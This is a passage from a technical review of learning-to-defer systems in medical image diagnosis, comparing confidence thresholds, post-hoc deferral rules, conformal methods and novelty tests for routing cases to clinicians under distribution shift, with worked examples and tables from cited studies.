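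The share of cases on which at least one party was right is too high a target for the routing. Suppose the classifier and the dermatologist are each right on 75% of a set of lesions that look alike, and err independently. At least one of them will be right on about 94% of the lesions (1 − 0.25 × 0.25), but no rule that uses only the photographs has an expected accuracy above 75%. Small groups also inflate the target, because the party that scored higher in the sample may have been lucky. Choosing the better party on one half of the sample and scoring that choice on the other half removes this bias.

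The developer should first report system accuracy on the shifted data at the threshold the system would use, which is set on familiar data. The developer should then report accuracy at the best threshold for the shifted data. The difference between the two figures is the part of the loss that a new threshold could recover. If accuracy is poor even at the best threshold, the deferral rule is putting the cases in the wrong order.

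Konuk and colleagues report mainly what the best thresholds achieve. On images from unseen devices, the joint system's F1 was about 4% higher than either the classifier's or the doctors' alone, and it used 75% less of the doctors' time. On unseen hospitals and devices, the classifier alone lost the advantage it had over doctors on familiar data, and the joint system had to refer more cases to do well. The system deferred cases using a simple certainty threshold rather than a learned rule, so the result is encouraging for deferral under shift but is little evidence about learned routing. They warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar data, and that a clinic may have to collect new data to set it.

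### A direct test on eye images

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, by Wundram and Baumgartner, directly tests learned deferral on shifted inputs. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres in the eye, from photographs of the back of the eye. The 101,442 images came from a public screening challenge, and about 3% showed glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and built every method on the same type of image network.

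They compared two learned methods with five that defer when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The one-stage method trains a single network with an extra "defer" output, using a loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong designed to be realizable H-consistent, unlike the softmax surrogate. The two-stage method first trains an ensemble of networks, then feeds the ensemble's outputs and two measures of its uncertainty into a small network that either predicts a class or defers.

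The simplest of the five uncertainty methods measures how close the classifier's probability is to 0.5. The other four each produce ten predictions per image and measure how much they vary:

- An ensemble uses ten networks trained from different random starting points.
- SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights a network passes through during training, and draws ten sets of weights from it.
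- MC dropout runs one network ten times, switching off a random 20% of the units in one late layer each time.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each weight and samples from it.

With so few glaucoma images, a classifier that labeled every eye healthy would be right 97% of the time. Wundram and Baumgartner therefore measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on glaucoma and healthy images. They calculated it on the images that were not deferred, at each deferral rate. For the uncertainty methods, they moved the threshold in 200 steps. For each learned method, they trained ten models with different deferral costs.

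On familiar images, both learned methods at first deferred images they would have misclassified, but their performance began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Slight changes in the cost greatly changed the deferral rate, and high rates were hard to reach. The two-stage method mostly deferred images of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Three of the uncertainty methods (the simple score, SWAG and the Bayesian network) improved steadily as they deferred more, while MC dropout got steadily worse.

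Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise at five strengths and mainly reported results for the middle one. Blur made little difference to most methods. Under noise, the two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate, which means it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. The one-stage method became even more sensitive to the deferral cost, and its deferral rate sometimes fell when that cost was lowered. Among the uncertainty methods, SWAG did best and MC dropout worst. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as they should under noise, but the Bayesian network's scores were so small that choosing a threshold would be impractical.

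### What the glaucoma results can support

Some of these faults were present before any shift. On familiar images, the two-stage method already disproportionately deferred glaucoma cases, and both learned methods responded erratically to the cost. Noise eliminated the two-stage method's early improvement and caused the one-stage deferral rate to move in the wrong direction. It also disturbed the simple uncertainty score, so the results don't support a clear division between fragile learned rules and robust uncertainty methods.

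The learned methods' curves may be erratic partly because each point came from a separately trained network, which mixes chance differences between training runs with the effect of the cost. A single network with a "defer" output also supplies a score, the amount by which that output exceeds the largest class output, and lowering the threshold for deferral on this score can never reduce the deferral rate. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, draw their curves by moving the threshold on one trained scorer, and average over 11 runs.

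The losses matter too. As Wundram and Baumgartner print them, neither contains an expert's answer. The two-stage loss is Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate with a constant β in place of 1{m = y}:

−log p_y − β · log q

By the same calculation as in the first section, the ideal outputs are proportional to the class probabilities and β, so the ideal rule is a reject option with a fixed threshold: it defers when β is at least as large as the highest class probability. With two classes, the highest probability always lies between 0.5 and 1, so all deferral rates from 0% to 100% correspond to values of β within that range. If most images have a highest probability above 0.95, for example, a small change in β near that value will change the deferral decision for a large share of them. This may account for some of the sensitivity. Because the threshold is the same for every image, the experiment tested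 learned rejection and could not show whether a rule that had learned an expert's strengths would keep using them correctly on shifted images.

The study also did not measure how well ophthalmologists read the deferred images, so it reports no system accuracy, which makes the falling curves harder to interpret. A tenth of the data is about 10,144 images, of which some 304 would show glaucoma. Without deferral, the two-stage model was right on 44.2% of glaucoma images and 98.1% of healthy ones, so it would call glaucoma on about 134 diseased eyes and 187 healthy ones. Suppose the rule deferred those 321 images to an ophthalmologist who was right on 90% of the glaucoma images and 90% of the healthy ones. System accuracy would rise from 96.5% to 98.0%, and system balanced accuracy would fall only from 71% to 70%. Balanced accuracy on the kept images would drop to 50%, because the classifier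 would miss every glaucoma image left. The two-stage method may have learned a bad shortcut, as Wundram and Baumgartner believe, but their measure would also penalise a rule that sent every suspected case to a doctor.

Blur and noise were the only shifts that allowed a comparison of the routing. Most of the realistic image faults considered as additional shifts were already in the training data, and every classifier failed on photographs from a camera that the training data did not include. The table gives accuracy without deferral.

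| Method | Glaucoma, familiar cameras | Healthy, familiar cameras | Glaucoma, new camera | Healthy, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple uncertainty score | 53% | 94% | 4% | 85% |
| Ensemble | 49% | 98% | 4% | 97% |
| SWAG | 71% | 85% | 71% | 21% |
| Bayesian network | 39% | 96% | 17% | 92% |
| MC dropout | 65% | 89% | 29% | 81% |
| Learned, one-stage | 64% | 85% | 58% | 51% |
| Learned, two-stage | 44% | 98% | 0% | 99% |

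Balanced accuracy with the new camera ranged from 44% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Wundram and Baumgartner concluded that testing deferral on these images would be meaningless. That is reasonable if the test measures accuracy on the images the model keeps, since no selection of near-random answers is likely to be accurate. But this is the shift that matters most for a deferral system. If ophthalmologists can read the new photographs, the system should defer nearly all of them, and the deferral rate alone would have shown which methods came close to doing so. SWAG, the best method under artificial noise, classified most healthy eyes as diseased with the new camera, so its success under noise is weak evidence of how it would handle a real change of camera.

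Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge that they tested only two learned methods on a single dataset. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, who developed the two-stage method, had earlier reported a more favourable result in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (2022). In their tests on hospital records, insurance data and chest X-rays, performance rose steadily as the system deferred more patients. The glaucoma study thus gives a developer good reason to test a learned rule on shifted data, but much weaker reason to expect learned rules in general to do worse than the alternatives.

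### How little direct evidence there is

Several other experiments that seem to test learned routing under shift change something else. Soen and colleagues report that their deferral method is robust across corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and medical image collections. They corrupted only the data used to train the classifier and the larger model that served as the expert, for example by flipping labels or removing most images of some classes. They fitted and tested the deferral rule on clean data. The results show that the rule can cope with flawed models when it is fitted on the same kind of cases it will later route. One rival method, which predicts the difference between the two models' correctness, was among the best in some of these settings but failed badly in another, so a developer should not rely on results from a single setting.

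Dang and colleagues tested their system on noisy images, where it reached 65.2% accuracy, against 61.5% for a baseline that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5. But the system learned from feedback on those images as it went along, so a developer can't use the result to predict how a frozen rule would perform when a new camera is first used. Mou and colleagues vary the reliability of the experts, but not the inputs, in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection.

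In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum and colleagues tested a change in class frequencies but left out-of-distribution cases to future work. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a version for covariate shift that sends every case flagged by a separate detector to a person instead of letting the learned rule decide.

Of these experiments, only the glaucoma study shows a jointly trained rule failing on shifted inputs, and none shows one maintaining its performance. None tests a frozen, jointly trained rule on shifted inputs with real experts' answers to those same inputs.

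## Choosing between joint training, a separate deferral rule and an uncertainty threshold

There is little direct evidence on how well learned routing works when the data shifts, so a developer has to compare designs by what each uses from the training data and how much work it would take to repair. A confidence threshold uses the classifier's probabilities and one cut-off. A post-hoc rule also uses a record of whether the classifier and the experts were right on past cases. Joint training uses that record to train the classifier itself, so a change in the experts can mean retraining the classifier too.

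### When confidence alone is enough

A confidence threshold is the cheapest option. The developer only has to pick the cut-off on validation cases. This requires no expert answers, although the developer needs some to check the result. Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out when ignoring the expert does no harm. If each deferral costs c, the best rule for a fixed classifier defers when

P(m = y | x) − P(h(x) = y | x) > c

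A confidence threshold uses only the classifier's probability of being right. It still achieves the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if the expert's advantage over the classifier grows as that probability falls. This holds, for example, if the expert is equally accurate on every input.

In the dermatology clinic, the dermatologist who scores 0.80 on group C outscores the classifier by 25 points on C and 15 on B but scores 5 points lower on A, so it is right to defer the classifier's weakest groups first. The same order wastes deferrals with the dermatologist who scores 0.50 on C, because that is 5 points below the classifier. If the classifier is confidently wrong on C, an uncertainty threshold leaves those cases with the classifier, whichever dermatologist is on duty.

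Jitkrittum and colleagues used ImageNet to test how well a confidence threshold works when the expert is specialised. The classifier was a small network trained on all the classes, and the expert was a larger network trained on every dog photograph and a varying share of the rest. When the expert had seen all the photographs, the threshold did about as well as a rule that compared the two networks' confidence. When the expert had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog photographs, the threshold still sent it non-dog photographs and did much worse than the comparison rule. The comparison rule runs the expert on every case, so it can measure how much accuracy is available but cannot save the expert's time.

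### Cases that neither party gets right

Low confidence can also mean that nobody can answer the case. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this by giving random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The network that could defer and the network it deferred to did equally badly on those classes. The confidence threshold deferred such images anyway, while rules trained on both networks' past results kept them and were more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates.

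Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 lesions, of which 200 belong to group B and 100 to a new group D, on which the classifier and the dermatologist are each right 40% of the time. The dermatologist has time for 150 lesions. A threshold on well-calibrated confidence defers all of D first and then 50 lesions from B, for an expected gain of 50 × 0.15 = 7.5 correct diagnoses. Deferring 150 lesions from B instead would gain 22.5. Leaving D to the classifier saves the dermatologist's time, but the classifier will still be wrong on 60% of D, so the clinic should mark those diagnoses as unreliable and perhaps order biopsies.

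### Fitting a rule to a fixed classifier

A post-hoc rule directly estimates the expert's advantage over the classifier. The developer collects the expert's answers on labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, because the classifier would look too accurate on its own training cases. In the version that Jitkrittum and colleagues call Diff-01, each case gets a target of 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the classifier was right, and 0 otherwise. A small network learns to predict this target from the classifier's class probabilities, and the system defers when the prediction exceeds c.

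They also tried predicting the expert's confidence, or the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct label. Those versions need an expert that outputs probabilities, so a clinic with human experts would normally use Diff-01. None of the versions helps much if the expert's errors are unpredictable, because the network then predicts roughly the same expert accuracy for every case and the rule becomes a confidence threshold. The overfitted rule described earlier was a Diff-01 rule for a dog specialist whose advantage was hard to predict.

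Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues present CoDoC, a simpler post-hoc rule for yes-or-no diagnoses, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC decides whether to defer using only the classifier's disease score, a number between 0 and 1. To fit the rule, the developer needs each past patient's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, but not the image. CoDoC compares the classifier with the clinicians across the range of scores and learns which scores to defer. If clinicians were right on 85% of patients with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and the classifier on 65%, the system would defer those patients to the clinicians. The deferred range does not have to be centred on 0.5, because clinicians may be better at checking weak positives than weak negatives.

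The "expert" in CoDoC can be a whole clinical procedure, such as UK breast screening, where two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this procedure at the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so these figures do not measure how CoDoC performs in live use.

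A rule with a single input needs relatively few cases to fit and has little room to overfit, but it depends on each score keeping its meaning. Suppose a new camera raises every score by 0.2. A lesion that used to score 0.6 now scores 0.8, so the system classifies it instead of deferring. A clearly benign lesion that used to score 0.2 now scores 0.4 and is deferred. The clinic can refit the deferral band without changing the classifier, but only after collecting diagnoses and clinicians' opinions for patients photographed with the new camera.

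Soen and colleagues fit a post-hoc rule in another way. They enter each training case twice, once for the classifier and once for the expert, and weight each entry by how well that party did. In the simplest version, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight e^(−1/γ), which is 0.135 if the developer sets γ to 0.5. A small network learns to tell the two weighted sets apart, and its output gives an estimate of

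average classifier weight at x / average expert weight at x

The system defers when this ratio is low. The ratio is about 0.74/0.87 = 0.85 for group B, 1.05 for group A and exactly 1 for group D, so a threshold of 0.9 would defer only group B. The developer can change the deferral rate by moving the threshold, but the proof of consistency covers only one threshold at a time. Changing γ requires retraining the rule.

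On clean data, the density-ratio method, Diff-01 and a confidence threshold performed similarly. They differed when the models were flawed or specialised. On a collection of skin-lesion images, with an expert network that had trained on only 20% of the images outside its specialism, both the confidence threshold and an earlier two-stage loss did extremely badly. Diff-01 did better than the density-ratio method there, though its results varied more between runs. The experiment supports fitting a rule to the expert's strengths, but it doesn't show that this works under shift, because the cases to be routed were all clean.

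### Deferring without training a rule

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, replace the learned rule with conformal prediction, a way of turning a classifier's probabilities into a set of plausible labels. The procedure has three steps:

1. On a separate set of labelled cases, the developer measures how atypical each correct label looks to the classifier, for instance as 1 minus its probability. For a 5% error rate, the developer finds the value that 95% of these scores stay below.
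2. For a new case, the system lists every label whose score is below that value. If the value is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability above 0.15.
3. If the list has one label, the classifier answers. If it has several, the case goes to the expert who has been best at telling those particular labels apart.

For a list of "melanoma" and "benign mole", the system calculates each expert's accuracy on past cases where the correct diagnosis and the expert's answer were both on the list. If the list is empty, it chooses the expert with the best overall accuracy. When a dermatologist leaves or joins, the clinic updates the records without retraining anything.

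Bary and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images that 2,571 people had labelled, with 1,000 images for calibration and about 20 answers per class from each person. The best version reached 99.57% accuracy, compared with 92.39% for the classifier alone and 98.95% for asking the most accurate person available for each image. However, it deferred an average of 5,645 of the 9,000 test images, or 63%. On a second set of images, the method reached 99.40%, compared with 99.14% for the classifier alone. In that test, however, the people had labelled distorted photographs while the classifier received clean ones.

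The system needs a lot of data on each expert. In one configuration, its accuracy fell below that of the best available person when it had only about 15 answers per class, or 150 per person. Bary and colleagues also tried removing the better annotators. With only the weakest quarter left, the system's lead over the best available person grew from 0.39 to 3.03 percentage points. However, they chose a new error rate for each team, so the result does not show what would happen in a clinic if its experts got worse while the chosen error rate stayed the same.

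The list is guaranteed to include the correct label at the chosen rate only if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. A new camera breaks this condition, and Bary and colleagues did not test such a shift. The method also shares two faults with a confidence threshold. If the classifier confidently misdiagnoses an unfamiliar lesion, the list has only one label and the case stays with the classifier. If neither the classifier nor the experts can diagnose a lesion, the list is long and the case still goes to an expert, because the experts' accuracy affects who receives a case but, once the error rate is set, not whether the system defers it.

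### When a new site scrambles the order of confidence

Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) found in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* that several strong methods for estimating uncertainty did not solve the problem of confident mistakes. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on American photographs (the EyePACS collection) and tested them on Indian ones (APTOS). The networks deferred the images with the most uncertain predictions first.

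One measure of the results was AUROC, the chance that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. AUROC on the kept images should rise as the network defers more. With an ordinary network, it fell on the Indian images from 0.91 with half deferred to 0.82 with 70% deferred. Such failures were largely absent on American images. On the Indian images, MC dropout started at 0.96 but averaged 0.86 over all deferral rates. A network with extra pretraining on unlabelled medical images started at 0.95 and averaged 0.82, and combining the two methods also failed.

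This happened because the network called some healthy Indian eyes diseased with more confidence than it called any healthy eye healthy. Suppose a network calls 600 images diseased and 400 healthy, and 30 of the diseased calls are confident mistakes. If one threshold applies to both kinds of call and defers half the images, it might defer 150 of the diseased calls and 350 of the healthy ones. If the 50 remaining healthy calls are correct, the network decides 80 healthy eyes itself and gets 30 of them wrong, or 38%. Raising the threshold increases this error rate because it defers the correct healthy calls before the confident mistakes.

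One remedy, split referral, ranks the images separately within each predicted class and defers the same share of each. In the example, the network would defer 300 diseased calls and 200 healthy ones. The 30 mistakes would remain, but they would make up 13% of the 230 healthy eyes. The clinic needs a batch of unlabelled images from the new site to set the two thresholds, and doesn't need to retrain anything. But if the network's diseased calls are more reliable than its healthy ones, equal shares would waste some deferrals.

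The other remedy, domain-adversarial training, changes the classifier. A second network learns to distinguish the old site's images from the new site's, while the classifier learns features that prevent this but still predict the old site's labels. Training therefore requires labelled images from the old site and unlabelled ones from the new site. The method works if the features that indicate the disease differ from those that indicate the site.

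Srivastava and colleagues also trained on one American chest X-ray collection, CheXpert, and tested on another, ChestX-ray14, for five conditions. The table gives results averaged over all deferral rates, and the X-ray results are balanced accuracy.

| Method | Retina, AUROC | Retina, accuracy | Chest, AUROC | Chest, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.868 | 0.917 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
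| MC dropout | 0.870 | 0.930 | 0.827 | 0.735 |
| Importance weighting | 0.851 | 0.915 | 0.822 | 0.761 |
| Split referral | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.880 | 0.844 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.882 | 0.846 |

In the chest test, the training and test data differed in their labels as well as their images. Each condition was present in 46–59% of the training cases but only 2–12% of the test cases, and the two collections had obtained their labels differently. As in the glaucoma comparison, all the figures describe only images that the network kept. They show that the remedies corrected how the network ranked images by confidence. No clinician read the deferred images, so it is unknown whether those patients would have got better diagnoses.

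### Retraining, refitting or moving a threshold

Moving the threshold can correct the routing only if the classifier is still less confident on the cases it should defer than on those it should keep. In the clinic's shifted mix, the classifier might be as confident on C as on A. A threshold high enough to defer C would then also defer A, and the dermatologist would see every patient. With the dermatologist who scores 0.80 on C, system accuracy would rise from 0.85 to only 0.87, compared with 0.90 under correct routing.

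To reach 0.90, the clinic has to refit the rule on labeled group C cases that include the dermatologist's answers. If the rule's only input is the class probabilities, it may also need the image or another feature to distinguish group C from group A. If the classifier performs close to chance, as every classifier did with the new camera in the glaucoma comparison, a new rule can do little except defer nearly every case until the developer retrains the classifier.

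A jointly trained system usually needs the most new data, because refitting it requires inputs, labels and expert answers together. The earlier learning-to-defer studies that Bary and colleagues surveyed used between 700 and 179,200 labelled samples. The hybrid loss of Montreuil and colleagues reduces one of the costs of joint training. For J experts, with u_j as the estimated chance that expert j is right and λ as the weight on the experts' part, the loss on a case is

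−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · log u_j + 1{m_j ≠ y} · log(1 − u_j) ]

The class outputs appear only in the first term, and each expert's output appears only in its own part of the sum, so adding experts no longer directly distorts the class outputs. With 8 to 32 nearly redundant simulated experts on CIFAR-10, system accuracy stayed at about 92%, compared with 91% for an ordinary classifier alone. Under one alternative loss, the classifier's own accuracy fell from 83% to 68% as experts were added.

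On a dataset of forest types with five models as experts, the hybrid system was 93.4% accurate, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary classifier. But the hybrid system's own classifier scored 94.1%, which suggests that deferring slightly reduced accuracy. Montreuil and colleagues did not test shifted inputs in their main experiments and left changing experts to later work. The separate outputs should still make repairs easier. If the developer freezes the shared layers, as Montreuil and colleagues did in a test with human annotators, refitting one expert's output does not change the class outputs or the other experts' outputs.

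The table matches these options to situations a developer might face. Its recommendations for use after a shift are based mostly on how the options work, because only the retinal and chest studies tested their remedies on data from a new source.

| Situation | Suitable option | What to redo after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is about equally good on all cases, and low confidence still marks the classifier's weak ones | Confidence threshold | Move the threshold; unlabelled cases are enough to restore a deferral rate, but not to check accuracy |
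| The expert has marked strengths and weaknesses, or many cases defeat both parties | Post-hoc rule on a fixed classifier | Refit the rule with new labels and expert answers |
| The diagnosis is yes or no, and the clinic has scores, opinions and outcomes on file but no images | CoDoC | Relearn the deferred range from new scores, opinions and outcomes |
| Several experts differ by diagnosis, and the team changes often | Conformal method | Recalibrate on new labelled cases; record enough answers from each new expert |
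| At a new site, confident mistakes fall mainly in one predicted class | Split referral | Reset a threshold for each class on unlabelled cases |
| The classifier itself does badly at a new site, and labels there are scarce | Domain-adversarial training, then a new rule | Retrain the classifier with unlabelled images from the site; collect some labels and expert answers for the rule |
| The classifier is too small to learn every group, conditions are stable, and expert answers are plentiful | Joint training, with separate expert outputs if there are several experts | Retrain the whole system if the inputs or labels change; if only an expert changes, refit that expert's output where the design allows it |

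## Adding a novelty test that sends unfamiliar cases to a person

A confidence threshold, CoDoC and Bary and colleagues' conformal method can all leave an unfamiliar lesion with the classifier when the classifier is confident about it. A novelty test adds a second signal by measuring how far an input lies from the training data, whatever the classifier predicts. The system can then send a person any input that lies too far away.

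### Why confidence cannot stand in for novelty

Suppose the dermatology clinic receives two lesions. The first belongs to a rare type absent from the training data, but it has the smooth outline of a mole, and the classifier gives "benign mole" a probability of 0.97. The second belongs to a type with thousands of training examples, 60% of them benign and 40% melanomas, so the classifier's confidence is 0.6. A confidence threshold defers the second lesion and keeps the first, while a novelty test does the opposite. A learned deferral rule can draw on past cases only for the second. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, 2026) makes a similar distinction for robots, between ambiguous situations and ones the robot cannot handle.

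Even a properly trained classifier can be highly confident about an unfamiliar lesion, because it divides a total probability of 1 among only the diagnoses it knows. Suppose a lesion has a 90% chance of being a new disease, a 9% chance of being a mole and a 1% chance of being a melanoma. A classifier that knows only moles and melanomas should ideally output 0.09/0.10 = 0.9 for "mole". It should output the same 0.9 for a lesion that has a 90% chance of being a mole and a 10% chance of being a melanoma.

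Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyse classification when one class is missing from the training data. They prove that, for some label probabilities, no fixed confidence threshold gives the same decisions as the best rule. In their setting, the best rule rejects a case when the classifier's confidence is above a limit that varies with the input, because a high probability of the missing class inflates the classifier's probabilities for the known classes.

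### The best rule when both signals count

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, work out how to combine the two signals. They assume that a share π of the cases after deployment are unfamiliar and that the rest come from the training distribution. The density of unfamiliar cases at input x is p_out(x), the density of training cases is p_in(x), and the classifier's chance of error on a familiar case at x is e(x). The penalties are fixed at 1 for an error on a familiar case, c for rejecting a familiar case, c_ans for answering an unfamiliar one and c_rej for rejecting an unfamiliar one.

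At a given x, answering has an expected cost proportional to

(1 − π) · p_in(x) · e(x) + π · p_out(x) · c_ans

and rejecting has an expected cost proportional to

(1 − π) · p_in(x) · c + π · p_out(x) · c_rej

The system should reject when the first is larger. Dividing by (1 − π) · p_in(x) and rearranging gives the rule that Franc and colleagues prove optimal:

e(x) + (c_ans − c_rej) · π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

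The left-hand side adds the expected error to a weighted ratio of the two densities. Where p_in(x) is zero, the ratio counts as infinite and the system rejects x.

Suppose 10% of the clinic's cases are unfamiliar, c is 0.15, c_ans is 1 and c_rej is 0.2. The weight on the ratio is then 0.8 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.089. The system rejects a lesion with an expected error of 0.4 even if the ratio is zero, but rejects one with an expected error of 0.05 only if the ratio exceeds about 1.1. For a lesion with an expected error of 0.12, a ratio of 0.34 is enough, so moderate doubts about the diagnosis and familiarity can together lead to a rejection that neither would justify alone.

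Narasimhan and colleagues reach the same form by starting from a total share of cases to reject, which the developer fixes. Their rule reduces to Chow's confidence threshold if unfamiliar cases carry no penalty, and to a cut-off on the density ratio if errors on familiar cases carry none. An earlier heuristic called SIRC multiplies a confidence term by a novelty term instead of adding them. In the version that *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) describes, the confidence term is zero at maximum classifier confidence, so no amount of novelty can trigger a rejection there.

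The theory rests on strong assumptions. It requires both densities, and it treats unfamiliar cases as having no valid label, so every answer to one costs the same. It also assumes that c_ans is larger than c_rej. And like the original reject option, it has no expert in it. For a deferral system, c should be the expert's chance of error on familiar cases at x, which I write e_m(x), and the same comparison of costs gives

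e(x) − e_m(x) + (c_ans − c_rej) · π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > 0

Here c_ans and c_rej are the error rates of the classifier and the expert on unfamiliar cases. If the expert errs more often than the classifier on these cases, the novelty term becomes negative and counts against deferral.

The choice of measure can hide whether a system combines the signals well. Franc and colleagues compared several scores on synthetic data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The classifier was wrong on 15.7% of the familiar cases accepted using the density ratio alone, and on 13.3% of those accepted using the combined score. Expected error alone could not meet the requirement. Two common measures gave opposite rankings of the single scores. The density ratio did better on AUROC (0.88 against 0.76), which here measures only how well a score separates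 familiar from unfamiliar cases. Expected error did better on OSCR (0.86 against 0.82), which also takes the classifier's accuracy into account.

### Estimating the density ratio

Training data gives a developer no direct information about p_out. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that, without such information, no learning method can guarantee a rule close to the best one for every kind of unfamiliar case, however much training data it gets. The same training set is compatible with many kinds of unfamiliar case, and each may need a different rule. A test built from training data alone therefore depends on a guess about what the unfamiliar cases will look like.

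Their remedy is to log unlabelled inputs after deployment. These are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases, and a second classifier can learn to tell the mixture from the training set, which gives an estimate of the ratio p_mix(x)/p_in(x). If a share φ of the logged cases is familiar, simple algebra recovers the ratio the rule needs:

p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − φ) / (1 − φ)

For instance, if a kind of lesion is three times as common in the logs as in the training data, and 80% of the logged cases are familiar, the ratio is (3 − 0.8)/0.2 = 11. Narasimhan and colleagues use the same correction and estimate φ from a small set of cases known to be familiar, since p_mix(x)/p_in(x) equals φ on an input that no unfamiliar case resembles.

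The logs help only if future unfamiliar cases resemble past ones. Narasimhan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on collections of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images in the logs were random pictures from a general collection, a rule that learned from the logs did worse on four of five test collections than a rule that used a ready-made novelty score and no logs. When the logs contained the same kind of unfamiliar images as the test, learning from them gave the best result on five of seven collections.

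A poor novelty score can also be worse than none. In another experiment, Narasimhan and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, with no examples of unfamiliar images, and combined its confidence with one of two ready-made scores. One is the size of the features the network computes from an image, and the other, the residual score, is how much of those features lies outside the directions in which training images mainly vary. The table gives the area under a curve of errors, where an error is a wrong answer on a familiar image or any answer on an unfamiliar one. Lower values are better.

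| Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | Confidence and feature size | Confidence and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.283 | 0.149 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

Adding the feature-size score made the results worse on all eight collections tested. Adding the residual score improved them on five and worsened them on three. The rule for combining the signals was the same throughout, so the outcome was decided by the quality of the novelty score, which depended on what the unfamiliar images were.

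### Scaling confidence by familiarity

The work above only rejects cases. In a thesis on fraud detection, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson (2024) describes two designs that build novelty into learning to defer itself. In a journal paper with the same title, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system in changing conditions should switch deferral policy according to its uncertainty.

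The first design, density-softmax, weakens the classifier's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A neural network condenses each case into a list of features. A second model, a normalizing flow, learns a reversible function f that turns the features of training cases into a standard bell-shaped distribution. The density of a new case then follows from

log p(x) = log p_bell(f(x)) + log |det Df(x)|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Pearson rescales the result to a score d between 0 and 1, close to 1 for familiar cases and close to 0 for unfamiliar ones.

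The system multiplies the classifier's raw score, or logit, by the density score d before turning it into a probability. With two classes and a density score of 1, a logit of 3 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−3)) = 0.95. At a density score of 0.1, the logit shrinks to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57.

Each expert has a separate model that estimates the chance that this expert will be right. If the system only shrank those logits too, every estimate would drift towards 0.5, and the system would have no reason to prefer the expert. So the design pulls the estimate towards the expert's average accuracy on past cases:

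adjusted logit = d · (estimated logit) + (1 − d) · (logit of the past average)

Suppose the model estimates that an expert has a 0.62 chance of being right on a case (logit 0.490), and the expert's past average is 0.80 (logit 1.386). At a density score of d = 0.1, the expert's adjusted logit is 0.1 × 0.490 + 0.9 × 1.386 = 1.297, or a probability of 0.785. At full density, the classifier's confidence of 0.95 exceeds the expert's 0.62, so the system keeps the case. At d = 0.1, the classifier's confidence shrinks to 0.57, below the expert's 0.785, so the system defers. Shrinking the expert's logit without pulling it toward the past average would have given 0.51, and the classifier would have kept the case. In this example, the decision flips when d falls below about 0.36.

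The example uses the same d for the classifier and the dermatologist, but the design gives each expert a density model fitted only to the cases that expert has labelled. A lesion can therefore be familiar to the classifier but unlike any case labelled by a dermatologist who joined last month. The system then falls back on that dermatologist's average.

The fallback assumes that an average calculated mostly from familiar cases also holds for unfamiliar ones. The estimated chance that the classifier is right is also flawed, because with two classes it cannot fall below 0.5, even though the classifier may be wrong more than half the time on truly unfamiliar cases. Pearson suggests letting this estimate approach zero.

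### Sending cases with an empty prediction set to a person

Pearson's second design leaves the learned rule alone and decides when to use it. It relies on density-based conformal prediction, which works as follows:

1. For each label, the developer fits a separate density to the training cases with that label.
2. On a separate set of labelled cases, the developer finds a threshold for each label that a chosen share of its cases, say 95%, exceed.
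3. For a new case, the system lists every label under which the case's density reaches the threshold.
4. If the list is empty, the case goes to the available expert with the best past average. Otherwise the ordinary learned rule compares the classifier with the experts.

The densities for "mole" and "melanoma" do not have to sum to 1, unlike the classifier's probabilities that Bary and colleagues use to build their lists, so both densities can be low. An ambiguous but familiar lesion has a reasonably high density under both labels, so it gets a list of two labels and the learned rule handles it.

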